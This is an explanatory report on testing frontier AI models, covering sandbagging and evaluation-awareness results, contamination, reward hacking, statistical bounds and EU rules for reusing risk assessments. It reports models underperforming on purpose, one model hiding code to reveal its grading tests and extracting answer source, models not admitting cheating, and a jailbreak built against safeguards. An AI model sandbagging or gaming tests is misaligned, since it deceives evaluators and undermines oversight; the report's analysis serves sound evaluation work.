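Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In one setting, a high score might lead the developer to remove the capability or block the model's release. Apollo compared the results with those from a setting without that incentive. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of questions correctly in the main test, where the incentive was to score below 50%, and scored 100% on two other variants.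 It was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's tests that did not sandbag on any task of this kind. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* had reported that GPT-5 underperformed to avoid losing capabilities, and Apollo had also found evidence of sandbagging in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo's methods can evidently detect sandbagging, which makes the GPT-5.5 result more informative.

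But in 52% of the samples with the incentive, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The figure was 0% in the comparison setting. In some samples, the model called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval". A model that recognises such a test may behave well because it is being tested, so its honesty there is weaker evidence that it is honest on other tests.

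The numbers reduce this worry somewhat. If both percentages describe the same samples, at most 0.4% of them contained wrong answers. Even if every wrong answer fell in the 48% without marked signs of awareness, the model was right at least 99% of the time in those too, so it did not sandbag when it wrote nothing about being tested. It may still have recognised the test without writing so. The news outlet Forkast reported that Apollo raised this possibility about a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo's point was that when a model mentions tests less often, it may be noticing fewer of them, or evaluators may be seeing less of what it notices.

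The GPT-5.5 entry in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* gives the overall verdict, that Apollo had no evidence of substantially higher risk than from earlier models, but omits the 52% figure. To judge the result, a reviewer needs scores from both settings, an awareness label for each sample, and reasoning traces (the model's written working), which developers do not always share. According to Apollo Research (2026), the EU Code calls for elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging and for safety margins that allow for uncertainty.

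Specialists disagree about how serious the problem is. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that developers are losing the ability to test models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for long-term goals. If Mallen is right, strategic sandbagging is currently less likely to explain a low score than a small budget or a poor harness.

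### Contamination and reward hacking

When test scores are used to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, scores that are too high are less dangerous than scores that are too low. But inflated scores can still cause false alarms, hide the difference between an older model and a newer one, and leave a large uncertainty when testers try to remove the inflation.

Contamination, where a model has seen a task's solution in training or finds it online during the test, is most likely in public tests. OpenAI uses publicly available hacking challenges, and GPT-5.5 did so well on them that the test could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Some of that success may have come from published solutions. AISI and METR keep many of their tasks private. To check for contamination, a reviewer needs to know when each task became public and when the model's training data ends, and needs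 a log of any web searches during the test. A score on newly written variants of the tasks is even better evidence. OpenAI also suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before working on it.

Reward hacking has caused more trouble in recent evaluations. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would take. METR has a model attempt each of more than a hundred software tasks in six independent runs, then fits a curve relating success to task length. Automated checks and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR finalizes the scores.

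According to OpenAI, automatic scoring first gave GPT-5.4 a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the correction no longer produced a usable result. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would be marked on. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

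| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating runs as failures can make a model look weaker than it is, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding those runs avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks anyway.

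METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. These are reasonable evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but a reviewer should assess this as a different argument from one based on a measured horizon.

AISI used an automated monitor to search for cheating in its cyber evaluations and found attempts by every model it examined. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning, so testers can't rely on models to report it. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and believes that undetected cheating has not inflated those results. To check a similar claim,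 a reviewer needs the flagged transcripts, a sample of unflagged ones, the rule for scoring confirmed cases, and the result under each plausible rule.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose that a test is free of all these faults and the model fails every time. How much that proves depends on the number of attempts. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails 30 times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

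(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Thirty failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 9.5% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who tries 20 times has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.905²⁰). The true rate may be zero, but the test has not shown that it is low enough to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
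|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 97.6% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18.1% |
| 1,170 | 0.26% | 5.0% |

The row for 16 attempts matches a real case. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 16 times on each of 15 cyber-range scenarios and counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once. In one scenario, the model had to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic to steal a key. It failed all 16 times, so the upper bound on its success rate in that scenario is about 17%.

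Results from small samples are also uncertain when a model sometimes succeeds. The same system card records one success in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, while AISI later reported three in ten. The 95% confidence interval around one success in ten runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so chance alone could explain the difference.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but results cluster by task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Thirty failures might come from five tasks with six runs each. If the model either can or can't do a given task, those runs provide only five independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of similar tasks it can do rises to 45%. Repeating a task that the model can never do also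 wouldn't improve an attacker's odds, though the attacker may be able to switch to another target. A reviewer needs the results for each task separately, because a pooled total doesn't show how they cluster.

More attempts can't make up for a weak test, because the bound applies only to the model in the same harness, with the same budget and level of effort. A thousand runs of The Last Ones at 10 million tokens would not have shown how the model would perform at 30 million.

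### Cost per success

An attacker who can retry cares less about the success rate than about the cost per success, which Irregular calculates by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI reports that its runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts at $10 each would cost $500 per success. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts at $2,000 each would cost $4,000 per success, even though its success rate looks far more alarming.

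When a model has never succeeded at a task, testers can't calculate its cost per success, but they can get a rough minimum from the upper bound on its success rate. After 30 failures at $10 each, they can't rule out a cost as low as about $105 per success. To lower the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts to 5%, a tester would need about 1,170 straight failures, which would cost roughly $12,000 for a single task at AISI's average price per attempt. A developer could afford that for a few decisive tasks but probably not for a whole suite.

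The price of a successful attack also depends on where the tester stops each run. If the budget per run is small, few runs succeed, so each success is expensive. If the budget is very large, the tester pays to continue runs long after the model has made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular found the lowest price between these extremes. A developer that reports the price only at its largest budget may make an attack look more expensive than it would be for someone who gives up on bad runs early.

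Cost per success is a good guide only if the attacker can recognise a success and can fail without consequences. Software often meets the first condition, because an exploit either works or does not, but repeated attempts against a defended network may alert its owners. In biology, laboratory experiments are slow and expensive, and errors at one step carry over to the next. OpenAI gives this as its reason for setting the level of concern at 50% correct answers in its protein test. A 2% success rate may be serious in cyber security but unimportant in laboratory work, so a report should explain which case applies.

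### Whether strong elicitation exaggerates the risk

Some of the methods that raise scores may also make a test unrealistic. Specialists spend weeks on the harness, the developer removes the safeguards, and the model gets tens of millions of tokens to attack a network that nobody is defending. Few criminals have these advantages. OpenAI warns that tests of safeguards can overstate how likely or severe a problem is if evaluators allow too large a budget. If developers restrict a model because of what it can do only in a laboratory, they may withhold it from people who would use it for defence.

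The part of this objection that is right concerns the target, not the elicitation. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, and AISI is planning ranges with monitoring and real-time response. Weaker prompts or a smaller budget would not make an undefended network more realistic, and would add a second error of unknown size in the opposite direction.

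The other conditions are more realistic than they sound. A run at AISI's 50-million-token limit costs tens of dollars at most, and prices per token tend to fall. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general methods, so a determined attacker could do more. Safeguards also don't reliably stop attackers. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration fault prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

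The objection is strongest where testers give the model help that an attacker would lack. In one of their two conditions, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, which made a considerable difference to the results on some tests. An attacker on a network gets similar feedback from the target, but someone asking for help with a pathogen usually does not. A developer can address this by reporting results with and without feedback, and at both low and high budgets. Results at low budgets indicate what an amateur could do, and results at high budgets indicate what a well-funded group could do. The number of people of each kind who would try belongs in the estimate of risk and is not a reason to test the model less thoroughly.

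## The European rule for relying on another model's assessment

Thorough testing is expensive, so developers have good reason to reuse earlier results when they release a similar model. Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out when they may do so. A company that has signed the Code may treat an earlier model as a "safe reference model". If a newer model qualifies as a "similarly safe or safer model", the company can skip several outside checks on it.

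### Which models can serve as a reference

A reference model must meet three conditions:

1. Either the model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or the company has taken it through the full risk assessment and judged its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The company knows enough about the model, including its architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards.
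3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

In the full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The AI Office only has to receive the resulting report, not approve it. Model K's developer reached a verdict that its evidence did not support, but K could serve as a reference once the AI Office had the report, and the mistake would carry over to any model that relied on K. Someone who spotted the mistake could still object that there were now reasonable grounds to doubt K's safety.

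Models that predate 10 July 2025, when the European Commission published the Code, can serve as references without any assessment under it. In a statement that day, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the advanced models on the EU market that the rules concern. The statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. All three models therefore meet the first condition by date alone. Reed and colleagues found the reports on these models incomplete, so a company could rely on an assessment of biological risk that outsiders were never able to check properly. This route becomes less useful as models improve, because a new model generally has to score no higher than the old one. By now it probably helps mainly small, cheap models.

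The reference model can come from another company. The Code presumes that a company knows enough about its own models. It presumes the same for any other model if the company has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model). Downloading another company's model would therefore not be enough for this presumption, because the parameters are only part of that information.

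"Safe" here describes a model's risk rather than its capability. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the Code, notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4 and two other models assumed as a precaution that these models might have reached a biological risk threshold. Such a model can still serve as a reference if its safeguards keep the risk acceptable, but the newer model then needs safeguards that work about as well.

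### When another model counts as similar

The newer model must also meet three conditions, which concern the ways it could cause harm, its test scores, and any other differences from the reference model.

The company must identify the newer model's risks and conclude that it does not reasonably foresee a "materially different systemic risk scenario". In the Code, a systemic risk is a large-scale risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A scenario is one way the harm might happen. If a new model can operate laboratory equipment and the reference model cannot, the new model might fail this condition even with the same score on every biology test, because it opens another route to harm.

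The newer model's benchmark scores must be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. Because of the word "all", a company cannot offset a higher score on one relevant test with a lower score on another. The benchmarks may be light-weight, but they must be at least state of the art, and the company must run them under Measure 3.2, the Code's main rule on evaluations. Companies may also run quick checks during development that do not meet the Code's standards for rigour and elicitation, but the requirement to follow Measure 3.2 suggests that these checks are not enough to prove similarity.

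The Code does not name the benchmarks, set a minimum number of them, or explicitly require the company to run both models in the same harness. A company could therefore compare a new score with an old one obtained under different conditions, unless the AI Office objected that the comparison was not rigorous.

The company may disregard minor capability increases that cause "no material increase in the systemic risk". A model might gain two points on a microbiology quiz, for instance, without becoming more useful to someone trying to make a weapon. This allowance is sensible, but it lets a company whose model scores higher argue that the difference does not matter.

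Finally, the models must have no known differences that the company could reasonably foresee raising the risk materially, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has risen. This condition covers changes that don't show up in benchmark scores. The relevant characteristics include "affordances", such as access to tools and computing power or the way the company distributes the model. If the reference model was available only through a filtered online service, a new model with the same scores but freely downloadable parameters would probably fail this condition, since users could remove its safeguards.

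Each comparison covers one specific version of each model, so a company that fine-tunes an exempt model for cyber security cannot automatically apply the exemption to the new version.

A company that adopted METR's template would presume that any model performing about as well as Claude Opus 4 and the two others on biological proxy tests had also reached the risk tier, unless later evidence showed otherwise. By contrast, the Code requires more than similar scores for a company to claim that a model is safe. It is reasonable to require more evidence for presuming safety than for presuming danger, because wrongly assuming safety can do more harm.

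### The safety margin and the assessment of each risk

Scores are uncertain, and a company may have limited knowledge of the reference model. The Code therefore requires the company to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when it judges the scores, the differences between the models, and how much it knows about the reference model.

This safety margin counters the leniency that the "negligible margin of error" allows in the rule on scores. Suppose the reference scores 40 and chance can move a score by three points either way. If the company treats one point as negligible, a new model that scores 41 passes, even though its true level could be as high as 44 and the reference's as low as 37. To build in a safety margin, the company could require a score well below 40 or ask more questions to reduce the uncertainty. The Code gives no figure for either margin and does not explain how to combine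 them, although a statistical test can combine them.

A company assesses similarity separately for each systemic risk. The Code specifies four that every company must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A new model might be no more dangerous than its predecessor in biology but much better at finding software flaws. The company could then use the exemption for biology but would need a full set of outside checks for cyber offence. Appendix 2 does not prevent the company from using different reference models for different risks.

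### What the company no longer has to do

| Duty | What the Code normally requires | What changes for a similar model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Qualified independent evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment | The company can omit this for the risk on which the models are similar |
| Free access after release | Independent evaluators can study the most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards | The company can omit this for the same risk |
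| Public summary of the Model Report | The company publishes one if that is necessary to assess or reduce risk | The company need not publish one |
| Public summary of the safety framework | The same | The company need not publish one if all its models are similarly safe or safer |
| Regular updates | The AI Office gets a new Model Report at least every six months for the company's most capable models | The company can omit these if the model is similar on every identified risk |

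It is less clear whether the company can also cut back its own assessment. Measure 1.2, which sets out the full process, requires an assessment before every release and does not reduce it for similar models. It lets a company avoid repeating parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments", but this covers only assessments of the same model. A recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation, is slightly broader. It lets companies avoid duplicating assessments that are "still appropriate" to the model's risks, without specifying whose assessments they are.

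Appendix 2 nevertheless mentions "exemptions and/or reductions", including in the full assessment. The exemption from outside evaluation explains the first term, but "reductions" has no obvious source and may be left over from an earlier version. Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies would have taken "safe originator models" into account throughout their risk analysis, which could vary in depth. In the final text, Measure 1.2 gives little support to a company that halves its own testing because of Appendix 2.

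The company therefore still has to run its own evaluations, send the AI Office a Model Report at release, monitor the model in use and report serious incidents. Everything in the table helps people outside the company learn about the model or how the company manages its risks, so the larger effect is that outsiders see less, though the developer also saves some work.

The rule on public summaries is also ambiguous. The exemption from regular updates applies only if the models are similar on every identified risk, but the exemption from publishing a summary doesn't state this condition. A company might claim that similarity in biology excuses it from publishing anything about cyber offence. That reading is weak because, under the Code, signatories should interpret every measure in light of the Code's aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

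### What the AI Office can see and demand

The developer can decide that two models are similar without the AI Office's permission, but it must explain in the Model Report how the reference model and the newer model each meet their conditions. If no outside evaluator took part, it must also justify that. A developer may cover several models in one report if their assessments only make sense together, which would let officials see the two models side by side.

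The report already contains a few samples from each evaluation. On request, the company must also provide a sufficiently large number of random samples, detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and evidence of its key decisions about risk. It must keep the main documentation for at least ten years after the model's release. Officials could use these requests to test a claim that two models are similar, for example by asking how the scores were obtained or why the company chose one reference model over another.

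The 15-day grace period for the full Model Report limits this check, because the interim report can omit the explanation of similarity and the reasons for not using an outside evaluator. Officials may therefore not see either until about three weeks after the model's public release.

A late report can also cause trouble for the company. Developers often release a large model and a smaller sibling on the same day. Until the AI Office receives the larger model's full report, that model arguably cannot serve as the sibling's reference.

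Following the Code, including Appendix 2, is not conclusive evidence under the Code's objectives that a company has complied with the AI Act.

### How small increases can add up

Suppose a fully assessed model scores 40 on a cyber benchmark and the developer's risk tier begins at 50. The developer treats an increase of two points as negligible. It then releases six more models, each scoring two points higher than the last.

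| Comparison | Highest permitted score, comparing with the immediate predecessor | Highest permitted score, comparing with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 44 | 42 |
| 3 | 46 | 42 |
| 4 | 48 | 42 |
| 5 | 50 | 42 |
| 6 | 52 | 42 |

If the developer compares each model with its immediate predecessor, every comparison is within the tolerance, but the fifth model reaches the tier and the sixth passes it. If it compares every model with the original instead, it can't use the exemption for any model that scores above 42.

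The developer should still catch the problem in its own assessment. For each new model, it must judge whether the risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin below the tier. With a margin of five points, the third model, at 46, would already be too close. But the developer chooses that margin and runs the tests, and no outside evaluator is required to have examined any model since the original. If the developer's elicitation is weak, the true capability could reach the tier well before the score does.

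### Whether an exempt model can become a reference

The chain in the example works only if each exempt model can serve as the reference for the next one. The Code does not address this directly, but a company could argue that it is allowed, since Appendix 2 does not exclude exempt models. A company that lawfully used the exception could also say that it had completed the full assessment required of every model before release, because that assessment includes the rule on outside evaluation and its exception.

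The wording on what happens when a reference loses its status suggests the opposite. The company may then have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the newer model. A model with unfinished parts has not completed the full assessment, so it does not meet the condition for a reference. The Code's instruction to interpret every measure in light of its aim supports this conclusion, since a chain of exempt models would defeat that aim.

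The better reading is that an exempt model cannot serve as a reference for the risk on which it used the exemption. In the example, the developer would have to compare each new model with the original and could go no higher than 42. To use the model at 42 as a new reference and move up to 44, it would first have to bring in outside evaluators and complete the assessment.

The argument rests on one phrase in a passage about something else, so a company acting in good faith might reach the opposite conclusion. The AI Office could settle the question with a sentence of guidance. Until it does, officials could ask for each newer model's score alongside the score of the last model that outsiders evaluated.

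### When a reference loses its status

New evidence might show that the reference model was more dangerous than the company thought, or that its safeguards no longer work. If the reference model stops qualifying, the company has six months to find another one for the newer model. If it can't, it must treat the newer model like any other and complete everything it skipped.

Six months is a long time in this field. OpenAI, for example, took less than four weeks to move Astra from a possible "Critical" cyber rating to a definite one. If the reference model turns out to be dangerous, a model that qualified by resembling it is probably dangerous too.

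However, the six months apply only to the skipped checks. If the newer model's risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards and restricting or withdrawing the model as necessary. The Code also gives a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model as an example of grounds for updating a Model Report. After an incident with the reference model, the company could therefore have to reassess every model that relied on it, well before the six months run out.

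### The case for the rule

Few outside organisations can evaluate models well, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The rule directs this limited capacity towards the models most likely to be dangerous. If a company has already had its largest model tested thoroughly, a month spent testing a smaller version that scores lower on everything would probably reveal little.

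The number of models could make this worse. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute site, the drafters said they had assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. But the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to narrow the scope and to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Without some exemption, evaluators and officials could spend much of their time on models that were no longer near the frontier.

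The rule also gives companies a reason to have their strongest models fully assessed, since one such assessment can make several weaker models cheaper to release.

### The case against it

The developer decides whether two models are similar, and it benefits from deciding that they are. Many of the terms it must apply, such as "negligible", "minor", "material" and "sufficiently wide", have no numerical definition. Tests go out of date quickly, which gave the drafters a reason to avoid fixed numbers. But without such numbers, two careful companies could reach different conclusions from the same scores, and it would be hard to prove a careless company wrong.

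The condition on known differences also favours developers that investigate less, because a developer that never checks whether a new training method has changed its model's behaviour will not know of any difference. The safety margin for uncertainty should prevent this, but only if the developer admits how little it knows.

Light-weight benchmarks may miss the capability that matters, because performance varies widely between areas of cyber security. A model could match its reference model on three tests and be far better at something none of them covers. An outside evaluator might find this by testing the model in ways the developer had not thought of, but the exemption removes that check.

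The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* aims to make measures "robust against misspecification or any attempts of circumvention", partly by avoiding unnecessary proxies. Appendix 2 relies heavily on a proxy, the benchmark score, but includes conditions on risk scenarios and other differences to compensate for the score's weaknesses.

These objections matter little for a smaller model that scores well below its reference and has the same safeguards, but they are much more serious for a new flagship that scores about the same as the last one or slightly higher. Appendix 2 applies to both, because a model can qualify without being smaller or weaker than its reference. The rule would be safer if an outsider had to review a company's argument that an increase did not matter before the company could use the allowance for minor increases.

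### Enforcement and use

The AI Office can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A reference model that was on the market before July 2025 is an existing model, so the AI Office cannot enforce the rules against it until 2027. The Office can enforce them from 2026 against a new model that relies on that reference.

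Only companies that have signed the Code can use Appendix 2 directly. The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, along with xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to decide whether an exempt model can serve as a reference.

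At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about models in real use could support monitoring after release and supplement testing before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information could show that a supposedly similar model behaves differently in practice. For an exempt model, much of it would have to come from the developer and its users, because outside evaluators lose their right to free access.

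Outsiders will also find it hard to tell when a company has used Appendix 2, because the company explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office and the exemption removes the duty to publish a summary. A release with no named outside evaluator and no public summary might suggest that the company used the exemption, but would not prove it. The company may have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, which the Code also accepts, or decided that a summary was not necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

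## How developers argue from one model's risk tier to another's

Developers also apply one model's risk assessment to another under their own policies, and they explain their reasoning in model reports. They use four arguments. A developer may argue that a new model is less capable than one it has assessed, or that it is more capable but not materially so. It may release one model in two versions with different safeguards and apply a single assessment to both. Or it may apply a higher tier's safeguards without determining whether the model has reached that tier. These arguments rest on different premises, so evidence that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

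### Less capable than an assessed model

Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, a month after the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives a short argument instead of new dangerous-capability results. Google had found that 3 Pro reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels, the tiers at which a model could help cause severe harm. Because 3 Flash was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro", Google concluded that it was unlikely to reach any of them either.

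The conclusion follows if 3 Pro is below each level and 3 Flash is no stronger than 3 Pro at the tasks that define that level. Being weaker overall does not guarantee the second premise. A small model trained heavily in computer security could be worse overall than a larger model from the same family but better at breaking into networks.

The two models score about the same in independent tests. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash* lists 152 points for 3 Flash and 153 for 3 Pro on the research institute's index, which combines many benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, 3 Flash scored slightly higher, with 34% against 31%. Neither figure measures skill with weapons or cyber attacks, but the overall gap is so small that 3 Flash could easily be the stronger model in one domain.

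In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) made the same argument, with the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reference. According to scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 31.0% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-bench 2.1, while 3.1 Pro completed 73.8%. In machine learning engineering, the scores were 22.0% and 42.6%. A model this far behind its reference would need a very unusual mix of capabilities to surpass it in a dangerous domain.

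The verdict on the reference model can also rest partly on tests of an earlier version. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google ran its full set of CBRN tests on "a similar earlier version" of 3 Pro, and outside testers also worked on an earlier version. Google judged that the final version was not materially more capable, and ran a few more CBRN tests on it as a precaution. It also considered early results from a laboratory trial in which novices used several models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The CBRN verdict on 3 Flash therefore relied on two inferences, first from an early 3 Pro to the final 3 Pro and then from the final 3 Pro to 3 Flash, and a mistake in either would have carried over to the verdict on 3 Flash.

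In cyber security, 3 Pro had already met Google's alert threshold. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set. In a newer set of 13, it solved none from start to finish. If those 13 are a fair sample, 3 Pro could still solve up to about 21% of similar challenges, by the usual 95% upper bound. Google does not mention the alert threshold in the 3 Flash model card.

### Not materially more capable

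Once a new model is stronger than the assessed one, the developer needs a different argument. Suppose that a tier begins at capability *T*, that the assessed model's capability is *R*, and that the developer dismisses any increase up to *d* as immaterial. The new model may then be as capable as *R* + *d*, so the developer can place it below the tier only if

*R* + *d* < *T*

The developer has to know how much more capable the new model is than the assessed model, and how far the assessed model was below the next risk tier. Even a small gain could put the new model in the higher tier if the assessed model was already at the edge of its own.

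Google made this argument in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) in May and in the cards for 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite in July. According to each card, the model "excels at agents and coding" but, compared with 3.1 Pro, has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the framework's risk domains. The table covers the Flash and Flash-Lite cards from December 2025 to September 2026.

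| Model | Card published | Basis for the verdict | Extra domain tests mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Less capable than 3 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | Less capable than 3.1 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Not materially more capable than 3.1 Pro | Cyber |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Not materially more capable than 3.1 Pro | None |
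| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Not materially more capable than 3.1 Pro | Cyber |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Full assessment of its own | Not applicable |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Not materially more capable than 3.7 Flash | None |

Only one of the seven models has a full assessment. Google does not cite the EU rule in any of these cards and relies on its own framework. That framework measures change from the last fully assessed version, so Google compared 3.6 Flash with 3.1 Pro rather than 3.5 Flash. This prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed, which can happen when a developer compares each exempt model only with the one before it.

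By July, though, 3.1 Pro had become a poor reference. In May, 3.5 Flash had beaten it on 10 of the 13 results that the card lists for both models, trailing only on academic questions, abstract puzzles and one test with long documents. In July, 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all ten results in the 3.6 Flash card, where Google still called 3.1 Pro "the most generally capable model as of publication". On DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, 3.6 Flash scored 49% and 3.1 Pro scored 12%. The July card omits the academic questions and the puzzles, so 3.1 Pro may still have led on those.

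Most of those gains have no obvious bearing on severe harm, but the gain on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, does. 3.6 Flash scored 63.9%, compared with 42.6% for 3.1 Pro, and Google's framework has a risk domain for models that speed up or automate AI research. Google needed to explain why a gain of 21 points was immaterial to that domain. The card contains no explanation, and the only extra testing it lists was in cyber security. Google was probably still right that the gain was immaterial. In August it fully assessed the stronger 3.7 Flash and found that the model could complete single coding tasks but could not link them into a research project without human help.

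Google also changed its tiers in April 2026, adding Tracked Capability Levels, which mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack analysis, praised them as an earlier layer of risk management. But Google had released 3.1 Pro before it introduced these levels, and the three cards from May and July refer only to the critical levels, so they don't show whether Google thought 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash had reached a tracked level.

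### How much room Gemini 3.7 Flash left

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) summarises the full assessment, which covers each domain separately. The model reached no critical or tracked level. It reached the alert thresholds for CBRN and cyber offence, but not those for harmful manipulation or AI research.

For CBRN, Google asked experts to try to extract help with two attack scenarios and compared the model's answers with what the experts could find on the web. The model gave a modest advantage. Some experts obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios, so Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold. Google judged it to be below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details. For cyber offence, the card reports only that the model reached the alert threshold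 but not the critical level.

By Google's definition, an alert means that a successor to 3.7 Flash might cross the threshold before the next full assessment. In the terms used above, *R* was close to *T*, so only a small *d* would be safe.

Outsiders cannot tell how small, because the summary gives neither the average expert score nor the score that would have meant a critical level. When Google first published the card, readers had only this summary. Google DeepMind promised that the full framework report would follow "shortly" and later added a link.

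Two of the summary's findings are also hard to reconcile. Google ruled out the lower, tracked level for CBRN because the model lacked the expert knowledge and depth to complete its priority attack scenarios. Yet when assessing the higher level, Google found that some experts had obtained usable information for entire scenarios. The two findings may concern different scenarios or different kinds of user. Readers need to know which, because a model that falls short of the lower level should be further from the higher one than an alert suggests.

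One of Google's reasons for the CBRN verdict will probably also be weaker for the next model. Developers are training models to work longer with less guidance, so a successor may need less expert steering even if it knows no more biology.

### What Google published about Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash three weeks after 3.7 Flash, making it the fourth Flash model in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). A company releasing models this quickly can hardly run a full round of expert tests on each one, so it will rely on some results from earlier models.

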